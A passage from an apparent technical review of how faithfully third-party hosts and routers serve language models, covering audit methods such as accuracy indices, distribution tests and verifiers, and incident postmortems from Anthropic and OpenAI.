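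| DeepInfra | 93.3 | 93.3 | 98 |
| Nebius (Base) | 93.3 | 93.3 | 102 |
| Fireworks | 93.3 | 93.3 | not listed |
| CompactifAI | 36.7 | not listed | not listed |

Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so 93.3% means 28 problems right and Azure's first score means 24. If a run were 30 independent questions with a 93.3% chance of success on each, the median of 32 runs would have a standard error of about one point. A median moves in coarse steps, so a tiny difference could produce Parasail's one-problem gap, but chance does not plausibly explain Azure's four-problem gap.

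Lucas Pickup of Microsoft said Azure scored low because it was running an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so every request ran at medium. Microsoft fixed the fault within days, and Azure's median rose to 93.3%. CompactifAI's median was only 11 problems out of 30, which Willison thought was partly because the company heavily compresses its models. Its press release says the compressed models keep their original accuracy. Willison found no explanation for Amazon's score. Epoch AI found that Amazon did not receive the effort setting from OpenRouter, which would have a similar effect to Azure's fault, but that finding concerns requests sent through OpenRouter.

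The order of the hosts had changed a great deal by November 2026. Amazon had the highest index, and Together AI, which had shared first place on AIME, had one of the two lowest. The five hosts new to the list (Baseten, CoreWeave, Crusoe, SambaNova and Scaleway) scored between 98% and 100%. The newer index uses different tests, so Together AI's lower position does not necessarily mean that its copy became worse at math.

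### Measuring against a self-hosted reference

Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the Endpoint Accuracy Index in August 2026. The firm runs the official weights itself, following the developer's instructions, and gives the same three tests to its copy and to every endpoint. According to Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology*, the reference copy of gpt-oss-120b runs in SGLang on eight Nvidia B200 chips, with most weights in the model's native 4-bit format. The firm publishes the launch settings, so anyone with the hardware can rebuild the reference copy.

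The tests are 500 tool-calling tasks, 250 hard academic questions and 25 questions about sets of documents that run to about 100,000 tokens. The firm runs the tool-calling test three times and the other two ten times each. If an endpoint's accuracy on the three tests is *a₁*, *a₂* and *a₃*, and the reference's is *r₁*, *r₂* and *r₃*, then

index = 100 × (*a₁*/*r₁* + *a₂*/*r₂* + *a₃*/*r₃*) / 3.

On tool calling, some gpt-oss-120b endpoints scored 22%, compared with 37% for the reference, a ratio of 0.59. An endpoint with that one weakness and perfect scores elsewhere would have an index of 86%. An index of 78%, like Google's, requires a total loss of 66 points across the three ratios. An endpoint can also exceed 100% by luck, or because it parses tool calls better than the reference. The firm calculates a 95% confidence interval for each result and treats an endpoint as equal to the reference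 if the interval includes 100%.

The low scores often had ordinary causes. Some hosts of gpt-oss-120b parsed tool calls badly, cut off long documents, or produced far fewer reasoning tokens than the reference at the same effort setting. For GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, low limits on reply length stopped the model before it finished reasoning, and the endpoints with the lowest limits got half the reference's score or less on the academic questions. Most endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference.

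The firm uses the highest reasoning mode, the longest reply and the largest context window that each endpoint supports. This is a fair way to compare hosts, but it measures each endpoint at its best, so a customer who keeps the default settings may get a weaker service than the index suggests.

In its comparison of hosts on GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI ran the test four times per host, retried each failed request up to three times, and counted any remaining failure as a wrong answer. Four runs of 198 questions give 792 answers, so the standard error of a 70% score is about 1.6 percentage points. Some hosts returned rate-limit errors, especially for GLM-4.6, while others sent empty or truncated replies. SiliconFlow and Cerebras, for example, cut some replies off below their advertised limits. A low score in this comparison can therefore result from a busy server, which affects customers but is not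 evidence of a difference in the weights.

Epoch AI dropped hosts whose reply limits were too low for the test. gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens for some GPQA questions, and hosts such as Novita had lower caps. Customers still use these hosts, so the comparison leaves out some of the configurations that differ most from the reference. Hosts were also noticeably worse at serving the newer GLM-4.6 than the established Qwen3. This affects testers, who want results soon after release, when hosting faults are most common. OpenRouter paid for the credits Epoch AI used in its experiments on the platform.

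### Moonshot's verifiers

Moonshot AI had a commercial reason to check other companies' copies of its models. Its Kimi K2 can act as an agent by calling tools such as a search engine, and the company's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) describes the model's performance as inconsistent across hosts. The K2 Vendor Verifier replays a fixed set of conversations on a host, each with a list of tools the model may call, and compares the model's decisions with those it makes on Moonshot's own service.

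Let *TP* be the number of prompts on which both services call a tool, *FP* the number on which only the host does, and *FN* the number on which only Moonshot does. Precision is *TP*/(*TP* + *FP*), recall is *TP*/(*TP* + *FN*), and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A second measure, schema accuracy, is the share of the host's tool calls that have the required format. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a version of the test for a general evaluation toolkit, gives an F1 of 0.73 as the rough pass mark for Kimi K2 Thinking. A pass mark this far below 1 makes sense if the model is about as likely to call a tool as not on many prompts, since even a perfect copy would then sometimes call a tool when the official service did not.

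In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer describes running this test on 4,000 prompts. Moonshot's service made 1,286 tool calls, all valid, while the same weights in vLLM made only 218 valid calls. The main fault was that vLLM left out the prompt marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model continued the text instead of replying. After Moonshot corrected its chat template, the vLLM copy made 1,325 calls, with 82.0% precision, 85.2% recall and an F1 of 83.6%. Only 1,007 of those calls were valid, a schema accuracy of 76%.

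The remaining gap came from two features of Moonshot's service that vLLM lacked. The service renames old tool calls in the conversation to match the model's expected format, and a component called the Enforcer prevents the model from calling any tool that the current request does not offer. Without these features, the model on vLLM sometimes called a tool that appeared only earlier in the conversation. A host could therefore run the right weights and still fail the test, because the test compares it with Moonshot's whole service. The difference also matters for safety if an operator has withdrawn a tool and relies on the model not to call it.

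Moonshot released a broader test, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, alongside Kimi K2.6 in 2026. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* lists six checks:

| Check | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Parameter check | Hosts that do not enforce the required temperature and top-p |
| OCRBench | Broken handling of images (a five-minute test) |
| MMMU Pro | Errors in preparing images for the model |
| AIME 2025 | Cache faults and quantization damage that appear only in long replies |
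| K2VV ToolCall | Tool calls at the wrong time or in the wrong format |
| SWE-Bench | Failures in complete coding tasks |

A host has to pass the parameter check before the other checks begin. Moonshot has not released its SWE-Bench check, which depends on a separate test environment.

The parameter check comes first because Moonshot traced a significant portion of the low benchmark scores reported for K2 Thinking to wrong sampling settings. Moonshot's own service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in thinking mode, and checks that apps return the model's earlier reasoning with each new message. This prevents many mistakes, but it also means that a safety result obtained with greedy decoding on someone's own machine describes a setting unavailable to customers of the official service.

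Settings did not explain all the differences between services. On one public benchmark, Moonshot's own service and a third party's performed very differently, and further tests showed similar differences at many hosts. Moonshot now gives hosts early access to new models so that they can test before release, and it plans a public leaderboard of results.

The full set of checks took about 15 hours on two servers with eight Nvidia H20 chips each, or about 240 chip-hours. A hosting company can afford that for every major update, but few customers could. Moonshot also sells the service used as the reference, so it benefits when competitors score badly. However, most of the test is public, and a host that disputes a result can repeat it.

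### What a router adds

Routers are now a common way to access open models. OpenRouter had 8 million users and offered 400 models in May 2026, according to Axios' *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (2026). In August, the payments company Stripe agreed to buy it for more than $8 billion. By default, OpenRouter switches to a backup host when the preferred one is unavailable, even if the caller has listed which hosts to try first.

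*Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of how models perform on a graduate economics exam, checked the reply limits of every host on OpenRouter's lists on 27 May 2026 and excluded at least one host for each of twelve models. Excluding hosts by name is fragile because, if a host's name later changes, the exclusion no longer matches and requests can go to that host without an error. A list of permitted hosts avoids this if the caller also turns off backup hosts.

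Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, measured how much answers vary by having eight models label the ideology of sentences from British party manifestos, with 100 repetitions per sentence at temperature 0. They sent requests through OpenRouter to 33 hosts and ran five model configurations on their own hardware, producing about a million labels in total.

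Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of the sentences got the same label in all 100 repetitions through OpenRouter, compared with every sentence on the team's own hardware. A researcher who repeated the analysis through OpenRouter therefore could not expect to get the same data. This doesn't mean that most labels were unreliable, because a sentence whose label changes just 1% of the time has only a 37% chance of getting the same label 100 times in a row.

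For five of the eight models, most of the variation occurred within individual hosts, so fixing the host would remove less than half of it. This fits the earlier experiments on batching, in which other customers' requests altered the rounding. *Same Prompt, Different Answer* covers eight models and five commercial services. With greedy decoding and fixed seeds, the services reproduced their own outputs 22.1% of the time, while local copies did so 95.6% of the time.

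This noise makes it hard to compare two routes. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as a judge on two serving routes, with greedy decoding and identical prompts. The verdicts matched in 217 of 279 cases (77.8%). In 147 cases, the correct verdict was that the evidence conflicted, but the model wrongly chose a side in 71 of them on one route and 57 on the other. The confidence intervals overlap, and repeating the test on a single route might have produced some of the same disagreement. Even so, a safety test that uses a hosted model as its judge is subject to this instability.

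Closed models can also differ between routes, although their developers control the weights. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) measured how consistently seven models labeled 70 prompts through two routes each. With the same version and settings, the full output of Anthropic's claude-haiku-4-5 varied on 31 prompts through Anthropic's own service and on 2 through Amazon Bedrock. Its label varied on 4 prompts through Anthropic and on none through Bedrock, a difference that could be due to chance. The study detected no difference between routes in the labels of the other six models. Haiku was the only model that ran at temperature 0 without reasoning, so sampling may have hidden similar effects in the others.

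Researchers can at least record which host served the model. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) fixed one host for each run, switched off backup hosts, and tested both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B at two hosts. Its records confirm that none of the 200 runs switched hosts partway. The paper presents its results as describing each model on that particular mixture of hosts, a narrower claim than most evaluations make.

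### Comparing the text itself

Comparing scores ignores most of the information in the replies. Two copies of a model that both solve 28 problems may write very different text, and greedy replies provide little information about sampled ones. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test of whether two sets of sampled replies come from the same probability distribution.

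The test needs a measure of similarity between replies. Theirs is a Hamming kernel, *k*(*y*, *z*), which counts the positions at which replies *y* and *z* have the same token. Let *y* and *y′* be two independent replies from the reference, and *z* and *z′* two from the endpoint, all to the same prompt. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, is

MMD = E[*k*(*y*, *y′*)] + E[*k*(*z*, *z′*)] − 2E[*k*(*y*, *z*)],

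where E is the average over many draws. If the two sources are identical, replies from different sources agree exactly as often as replies from the same source, and the MMD is zero.

The formula has a simple meaning. Let *pᵢ*(*v*) be the probability that the reference puts token *v* at position *i*, and *qᵢ*(*v*) the endpoint's probability. Two reference replies agree at position *i* with probability Σᵥ *pᵢ*(*v*)², and a reference reply agrees with an endpoint reply with probability Σᵥ *pᵢ*(*v*)*qᵢ*(*v*). Substituting these gives

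MMD = Σᵢ Σᵥ (*pᵢ*(*v*) − *qᵢ*(*v*))².

The test therefore adds up the squared differences in how often each token appears at each position.

Suppose the prompt asks for a drink and each reply is two tokens long. Four reference replies are "green tea", "green tea", "black tea" and "black coffee". Four endpoint replies are "green tea", "black coffee", "black coffee" and "black coffee". The six pairs of reference replies agree on 5 tokens in total, an average of 0.83 per pair. The six pairs of endpoint replies average 1.00 matching tokens, and the 16 pairs of one reference reply and one endpoint reply average 0.875. The estimated maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is 0.83 + 1.00 − 2 × 0.875, or 0.08.

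A permutation test checks whether an MMD of 0.08 is larger than chance would usually produce. If the sources are the same, the labels on the replies are interchangeable, so the auditor shuffles them and recalculates the MMD. Eight replies can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways, and 17 of those splits give an MMD of at least 0.08. The *p*-value is 17/35, or 0.49, so the apparent preference for coffee is no evidence of a difference.

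Gao and her colleagues used far more data, drawing about ten replies of up to 50 tokens for each of 25 prompts that asked the model to continue a Wikipedia passage. In simulations, they compared the original weights with 8-bit, 4-bit and FP16 versions and with copies that added a hidden watermark to their text. With a 5% risk of a false alarm, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting these changes. FP16 was much harder to detect than the others. The test could usually detect further training after just 42 small updates, even when the new training data was code and the test prompts were not.

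The team then audited 31 endpoints at nine hosts in the summer of 2024, using four Llama models. An endpoint passed if it was consistent with either the full-precision or the FP16 weights. The test flagged 11 endpoints: all four at Perplexity, three at Amazon Bedrock, two at Groq, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Perplexity's copy of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the reference as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Running each set of prompts cost less than a dollar per endpoint.

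These results are out of date, since the hosts have changed their software and Llama 3 is an old model. The test could also have missed differences in the other 20 endpoints, because the hosts returned text rather than tokens, and comparing individual characters lowers the test's power. Percy Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that the team shared nothing with any host before publication.

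Flagged endpoints were not always less accurate. On a coding test, the MMD between two endpoints explained about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gaps. Some pairs had a large MMD but similar scores because both endpoints were usually wrong, in different ways.

Because the test squares differences in token probabilities, an endpoint could also double how often it begins to comply with harmful requests and barely change the MMD. If the reference opens 2% of its replies to a harmful request with "Sure" instead of "I", and the endpoint opens 4% that way, the first position adds only 0.02² + 0.02², or 0.0008, to the MMD. That position would add 2 if each source always gave one fixed first token and the two tokens were different.

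### When a correct copy fails the test

Cai, Shi and colleagues objected in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that a different inference engine can produce a large MMD even when the host is serving the right model. They cited Together AI as a reputable host with a large distance from the reference. This is a weak example because Together AI passed every test in the original audit. The engine experiments support the general point, since a duplicate start token was enough to lower a model's math score by several points. A failed test shows that the text differs, which can happen when an honest host uses a different engine.

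The team also showed how a dishonest host could pass the test. If a host sends a share *s* of its requests to a cheaper model, every difference in probability is multiplied by *s*, and the MMD by *s*². Replacing 20% of requests therefore leaves only 4% of the MMD. When Cai and colleagues mixed 8-bit replies into the original model's at that rate, the test did no better than chance. In principle, an auditor could compensate by collecting about 25 times as many replies, which would still cost at most tens of dollars per endpoint.

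A host could recognize audit prompts and use the genuine model only for those, and collecting more data would not help detect this. The paper treats this as a possible attack and doesn't accuse any host of it. Prompts from fixed public benchmarks are the easiest to recognize, while a customer's own prompts, which the test by Gao and her colleagues can use, are much harder.

Other methods that use only text did poorly. Trained classifiers distinguished quantized copies from originals with about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. Asking a model what it is revealed at most its model family. On 100 prompts with greedy decoding, no commercial service exactly matched the output of the team's own copy. Cai and colleagues found token probabilities more informative, but these also varied with the software and the chip, and many hosts reveal few or none.

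### Replaying the same random draws

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, tried to tell harmless rounding apart from real faults. The name stands for "divergence from reference". Their main method relies on how engines sample. Most engines add a random number to each token's score and choose the highest total. With temperature *T*, score ℓᵢ and random number *gᵢ*, the total for token *i* is

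*zᵢ* = ℓᵢ + *T* × *gᵢ*.

When the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, this gives exactly the usual sampling probabilities. The seed fixes the random numbers, so an auditor who knows the seed can feed the host's reply to a trusted copy of the model and work out which token the copy would have chosen at each step.

The score for a step is the trusted copy's highest total minus its total for the token that the host returned. In the earlier example, "I" has a score of 3 and "Sure" a score of 1, at temperature 1. Adding random numbers of 0.40 and 1.10 gives totals of 3.40 and 2.10, so the copy chooses "I". If the host returned "Sure", the step's score is 1.30, which rounding cannot plausibly explain. With random numbers of 0.20 and 2.19, the totals are 3.20 and 3.19, and returning "Sure" gives a step score of only 0.01, a difference that rounding routinely produces.

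In the team's tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Averaging the scores over 300 tokens separated a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly. The method also detected a wrong seed, a quantized cache and a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

DiFR partly addresses the objection about correct implementations. The auditor first collects scores from several acceptable setups, such as different types of chip, and flags only hosts that fall outside that range. This makes the test less sensitive. With two types of chip in the acceptable range, the test detected every fault in Llama 3.1 8B within a few thousand tokens, but it had difficulty detecting the change in temperature for Qwen3-30B.

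Many hosts don't let customers set the seed, but at temperature 0 the random term disappears, so an auditor can replay ordinary greedy replies without the host's help. The team did this with third-party hosts of Llama 3.1 8B in a small case study. A greedy audit can reveal quantized weights or a faulty template, but not whether the host handles temperature and top-p correctly. Wrong sampling settings were a major source of the anomalies that Moonshot investigated.

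A second method in the same paper needs only two tokens to detect a 4-bit copy. The host has to send a compressed record of the model's internal activity with each reply, so the method works only with hosts that cooperate. It also verifies only that the model could have processed the text, which the host could have generated some other way.

### A fidelity score for 78 endpoints

Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Token Arena*, applied the comparison of distributions on a larger scale. Their benchmark covers 78 endpoints at 33 hosts and gives each a fidelity score. They send 1,024 fixed prompts at temperature 0 and compare the endpoint's token probabilities with those of the developer's own service:

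*F* = 100 × (1 − *D*/*Z*),

where *D* is the symmetrized Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and *Z* is a constant that sets the scale. A score of 99.5 or more counts as faithful, and one between 95 and 99.5 as drifted. Anything lower counts as quantized or modified.

Endpoints serving gpt-oss-120b scored from 91.8 to 100. Thirteen endpoints in the BF16 group averaged 99.7. Six endpoints in an 8-bit or "Turbo" group averaged 92.1, and their accuracy on AIME 2025 was 9 points lower.

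The paper presents this as detection of undisclosed quantization, but the hosts' own labels defined the two groups. The result is useful because it shows that the score can separate endpoints labeled 8-bit from the rest, but it does not show that the score detected any undisclosed quantization.

The paper's introduction and a table caption give the largest AIME gap for gpt-oss-120b as 12.5 points, but the minimum and maximum in the table, 41.5% and 51.0%, are 9.5 points apart. Those accuracies are far below the 93.3% that most hosts reached in Artificial Analysis's test, so the two teams must have used very different settings. The paper counts 19 endpoints for the model, but its appendix names 24.

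The choice of reference is a larger problem. OpenAI had no service to compare against, so the team used Cerebras's BF16 endpoint as the most faithful copy. Because the model's official weights are already mostly 4-bit, a BF16 copy's extra bits do not make it more faithful. Artificial Analysis, which used its own natively 4-bit reference, put the Cerebras endpoint at 92% of that reference in November 2026. The two figures measure different things at different times, but they show how much the choice of reference affects whether an endpoint is judged faithful.

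The method also needs token probabilities. Cai and colleagues found in March 2025 that Amazon Bedrock and Nebius returned none and that Together AI returned only the probability of the chosen token.

### Why an endpoint differs, and whether it is less safe

An audit can show that an endpoint differs from its reference without showing why. Azure's score of 80% could also have come from quantization, a low reply limit or a bad template, and it took a Microsoft engineer to identify the cause as old software. Artificial Analysis can sometimes narrow down the cause by counting tokens. For two of the models it tested, the lowest-scoring endpoints produced about half as many tokens as the reference, which suggests length limits or reduced reasoning.

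Intent is even harder to establish. Artificial Analysis notes that hosts quantize weights and tune their software to cut costs, and sometimes ship bugs. Cai and colleagues frame their test as a choice between an "honest provider" and "substitution", but a bug makes the two distributions differ just as a deliberate swap does. Azure's quick repair suggests a mistake, but for most low scores there is no evidence either way.

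None of these audits measured whether an endpoint refuses harmful requests as often as the reference. Their prompts cover math, science questions, tool calls, images, long documents and Wikipedia passages. The quality of Kadadekar's nine copies changed by no more than 2 percentage points while their refusal rates fell by at least 10, so a host could have an accuracy index of 100% and still serve a less safe model. Gao and her colleagues' test might detect such a copy, but it would not show whether the copy refused more or less. The code released with *Token Arena* includes a probe for differences in refusals, but the published analyses cover only speed, price, accuracy, energy and fidelity.

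Hosting faults have already undermined at least one safety result. The 2026 LessWrong post *Not pinning your openrouter provider might invalidate your...* recounts what happened to a NeurIPS 2025 paper by Arun Jose, which reported that reasoning models sometimes write illegible chains of thought. In April 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist found that the capability and legibility of the model R1 varied widely between hosts that apparently used the same 8-bit precision. Jose accepted that "my results were contaminated by bad inference setups" and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims.

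The same post explains why a larger sample does not solve the problem. A router doesn't assign hosts at random, so a researcher might get a poor host for Monday's baseline and a better one for Tuesday's experiment. The experiment would then seem to have worked, and repeating each day's requests a thousand times would only make the false result look more certain.

Audits also provide little information about the time between them. Artificial Analysis dates each result and describes it as a snapshot. It repeats tests on a schedule and when a host asks, so a host can get its score updated quickly after fixing a fault but has no reason to request a test after introducing one. If a fault lasts four days and starts at a random time, a monthly audit has about a 13% chance of falling within it, and a weekly one about 57%. Li and colleagues recommend publishing the measurement period with every figure,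 along with the host, context limit and number of retries, so that readers can see which days a result covers.

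## Incident reports from companies that serve their own models

A company that serves its own model has evidence that outside auditors lack. Its engineers can check logs to see which server answered a request and which software change went live that day, then undo the change and see whether the complaints stop. In September 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published detailed accounts of faults that had made its products worse. OpenAI published one about its coding agent in October 2025. In all three cases, users complained before the company's own tests found the problem.

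### Three server faults at Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic sells Claude through its own service, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. It runs the models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and aims for the same quality on all of them. In August and early September 2025, it fell short of that aim. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) attributes the shortfall to three overlapping faults.

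The first was a routing error. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Anthropic's Sonnet 4, all of them short, went by mistake to servers set up for an upcoming context window of a million tokens. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, which sent many more short requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

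The second fault was a wrong setting on some TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so the answer to an English question might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The third was a bug in the compiler, the program that turns Anthropic's code into instructions for the TPUs.

| Fault | Models | Platforms | Duration |
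|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests sent to long-context servers | Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own service; Bedrock (at most 0.18% of requests); Vertex AI (under 0.0004%) | 5 August to 4 September, with the fix on every platform by 18 September |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own service | 25 to 28 August (Opus), 25 August to 2 September (Sonnet 4) |
| Compiler bug in token selection | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own service | Late August to 4 September (Haiku 3.5) or 12 September (Opus 3) |

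In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0, because steps of the calculation that ran at different precisions could rank different tokens first. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a second bug, in the compiler. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and the bug made this method return completely wrong tokens at certain batch sizes and in certain model configurations.

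The bug could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic has since switched to an exact method, accepting a small loss of efficiency.

Even after finding the faults, Anthropic was slow to learn their full extent. *Model output quality* (2025), a running notice on its status page, described the Haiku 3.5 problem as resolved on 9 September. Three days later, the company added that the same problem had affected Opus 3.

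### Why the average score barely moved

Anthropic did not publish how much worse the affected answers were, so the following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose Sonnet 4 completes 80% of tasks on a correct server and 60% on a wrong one. If a share *f* of requests goes to the wrong servers, the average success rate is

80(1 − *f*) + 60*f* = 80 − 20*f*.

With 0.8% of traffic affected, the average falls by 0.16 points, to 79.84%. With 16% affected, it falls by 3.2 points, to 76.8%.

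A tester who compares the service before and after the fault needs enough tasks to tell such a drop from chance. For an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of tasks in each of the two runs is about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²,

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the two success rates.

| Where the test requests go | Average success rate (%) | Tasks needed in each run |
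|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic, 0.8% affected | 79.84 | about 980,000 |
| Normal traffic, 16% affected | 76.8 | about 2,600 |
| Only the wrong servers | 60 | about 80 |

In a benchmark the size of GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, one or two questions would go to the wrong servers in the first case and about 32 in the second. Even in the worst hour, the loss would be about six correct answers, barely more than the standard error. But 80 short tasks sent directly to the long-context servers would probably reveal the problem. A larger benchmark therefore helps much less than knowing which groups of servers exist and testing each one with the kinds of request it receives.

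An auditor on Vertex AI would have been much less likely to get a misrouted answer. The misrouting rate there was 0.0004%, so the auditor would have needed to send 250,000 requests to expect one.

The average share of misrouted messages does not show how the fault affected individual users, because the routing was "sticky", meaning that once a wrong server had answered a request, follow-up messages were likely to go to the same server. If 0.8% of messages were misrouted independently, about 7.7% of ten-message conversations would contain at least one answer from a wrong server. If whole conversations were misrouted together, only 0.8% would be affected, but every answer in them would come from a wrong server. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted during that period. Anthropic did not say how many had most of their messages misrouted.

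### What Anthropic's checks missed

Anthropic says it normally runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements before a change goes live. Engineers also try the system by hand and release the change to a small "canary" group first. Willison's *Anthropic* quotes a passage saying that the evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting".

Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If an agent writes a line with a syntax error, sees the error message and corrects the line, a test that checks only the finished program records a success, even though the user waited longer and paid for more tokens. Anthropic also admitted that it relied too much on noisy evaluations. Each fault had different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints looked like random variation. When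 they surged on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

Privacy rules made the search harder. They limit when engineers can read users' conversations, particularly ones users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't examine the bad answers.

Anthropic responded by developing evaluations that better separate working systems from broken ones, adding a check for unexpected characters before each release, and promising to run quality tests continuously on its production systems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who objected that the company was relying on more evaluations when it seemed to lack unit tests, which check one piece of code at a time. The objection is somewhat persuasive for the compiler bug, since a test could compare the approximate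 method's tokens with the exact method's at many batch sizes. It is less persuasive for the routing error, where the individual pieces of code on each server may have worked as designed.

### The same model in a worse product

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code again complained about its quality. Claude Code sends the model a developer's request along with standing instructions, earlier messages and settings. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in how the product did this.

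The first was a deliberate change on 4 March, when Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long periods of thinking could make the program look frozen. In the company's own tests, medium effort had produced slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users could switch back, and Anthropic added notices to remind them, but most stayed on the new default. The company reversed the change on 7 April and, in its account later that month, called the lower default "the wrong tradeoff".

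The second was a bug that cleared Claude's earlier reasoning, which normally stays in the conversation so the model can use it to see why it made a particular edit. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it cleared the reasoning on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had acted as it did, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

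Anthropic described these idle sessions as a corner case, but Willison (2026) used them routinely. Willison had 11 open at the time of writing and estimated spending more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones. Testers who always start a fresh session would never trigger the bug.

Anthropic made the third change on 16 April, with the new model Opus 4.7, by adding an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had found no harm. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines from the instructions to see what each one did, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. One of many evaluations can fall by chance, but this one fell for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so chance is a less likely explanation. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

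"The API was not impacted," Anthropic wrote, referring to the interface through which other developers' programs call the model. This is consistent with the three changes, each of which altered what Claude Code sent to the API: a lower effort value, a command to discard reasoning, and different instructions. A tester who called the model directly with fixed settings should have seen no change from them. But at least one of the three was in force on about 41 of the 47 days between 4 March and 20 April, so an accurate API score would still have misled most people who used the model through Claude Code.

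InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) quotes a commenter who felt it was deceptive to change the system prompt after publishing benchmarks that used an older one. The commenter asked for at least a notice when the prompt changes. Anthropic announced tighter controls on prompt changes, including a broad set of tests on every affected model and gradual releases.

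Many Anthropic staff had also been using internal versions of Claude Code that differed from the public one. Two unrelated experiments helped hide the reasoning bug, one of them even in most tests of the public version. The bug had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. The company now wants more of its staff to use the exact version that customers get.

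### How far outsiders can check the account

Anthropic was slow to explain the problems. According to *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026), the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some customers suspected that it was short of computing power and was saving money at their expense. Anthropic told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but maintained that the problems had specific technical causes. It has also said that it never intentionally degrades its models. That is compatible with having deliberately lowered a default, because the default is a setting in the product rather than part of the model.

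Stella Laurenzo, an outside developer, analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had gone from researching code before editing it to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Both a lower effort setting and lost reasoning could produce these changes, and the analysis cannot distinguish between them. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account does not confirm all of Laurenzo's claims.

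The size of the decline is less certain. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, reported a 47% drop in code quality, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. Anthropic's only figure is the 3% decline on one evaluation, for one of the three changes. Nolan does not describe Kennedy's method, so the two numbers cannot be reconciled. Nolan also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. Differences this small between different models are not evidence that a product got worse.

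Anthropic's account also omits a complaint from Reddit users, who reported that Claude Code sent parts of their work to the smaller Haiku model more often than they expected and that they could see this only in the detailed logs. A person who selects Opus and reads its test scores may then get work done partly by Haiku.

### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

OpenAI received similar complaints about its coding agent, Codex, after launching the GPT-5-Codex model in September 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team found several small faults and changes in how people used the product, but no single large fault.

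When OpenAI ran the same evaluations on each type of hardware, some older machines did slightly worse. A separate analysis of which users kept coming back partly supported this finding, and OpenAI removed the machines. OpenAI has not published the size of the gap, but the result shows that differences between chips can matter in a large commercial service as well as in the experiments on small models.

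Another bug was in constrained sampling, which limits the model's choice of tokens so that its output follows a required format. The bug led to token sequences unlike those the model was trained on, and some answers switched language mid-sentence. OpenAI estimated that this affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Even if all of those sessions had failed, the overall success rate would have fallen by less than 0.25 percentage points.

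The team also looked at compaction. When a conversation nearly fills the context window, Codex asks the model to summarize it, clears the window and continues from the summary. Evaluations confirmed that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose, and a growing share of sessions used compaction. Average quality could therefore decline without any new fault.

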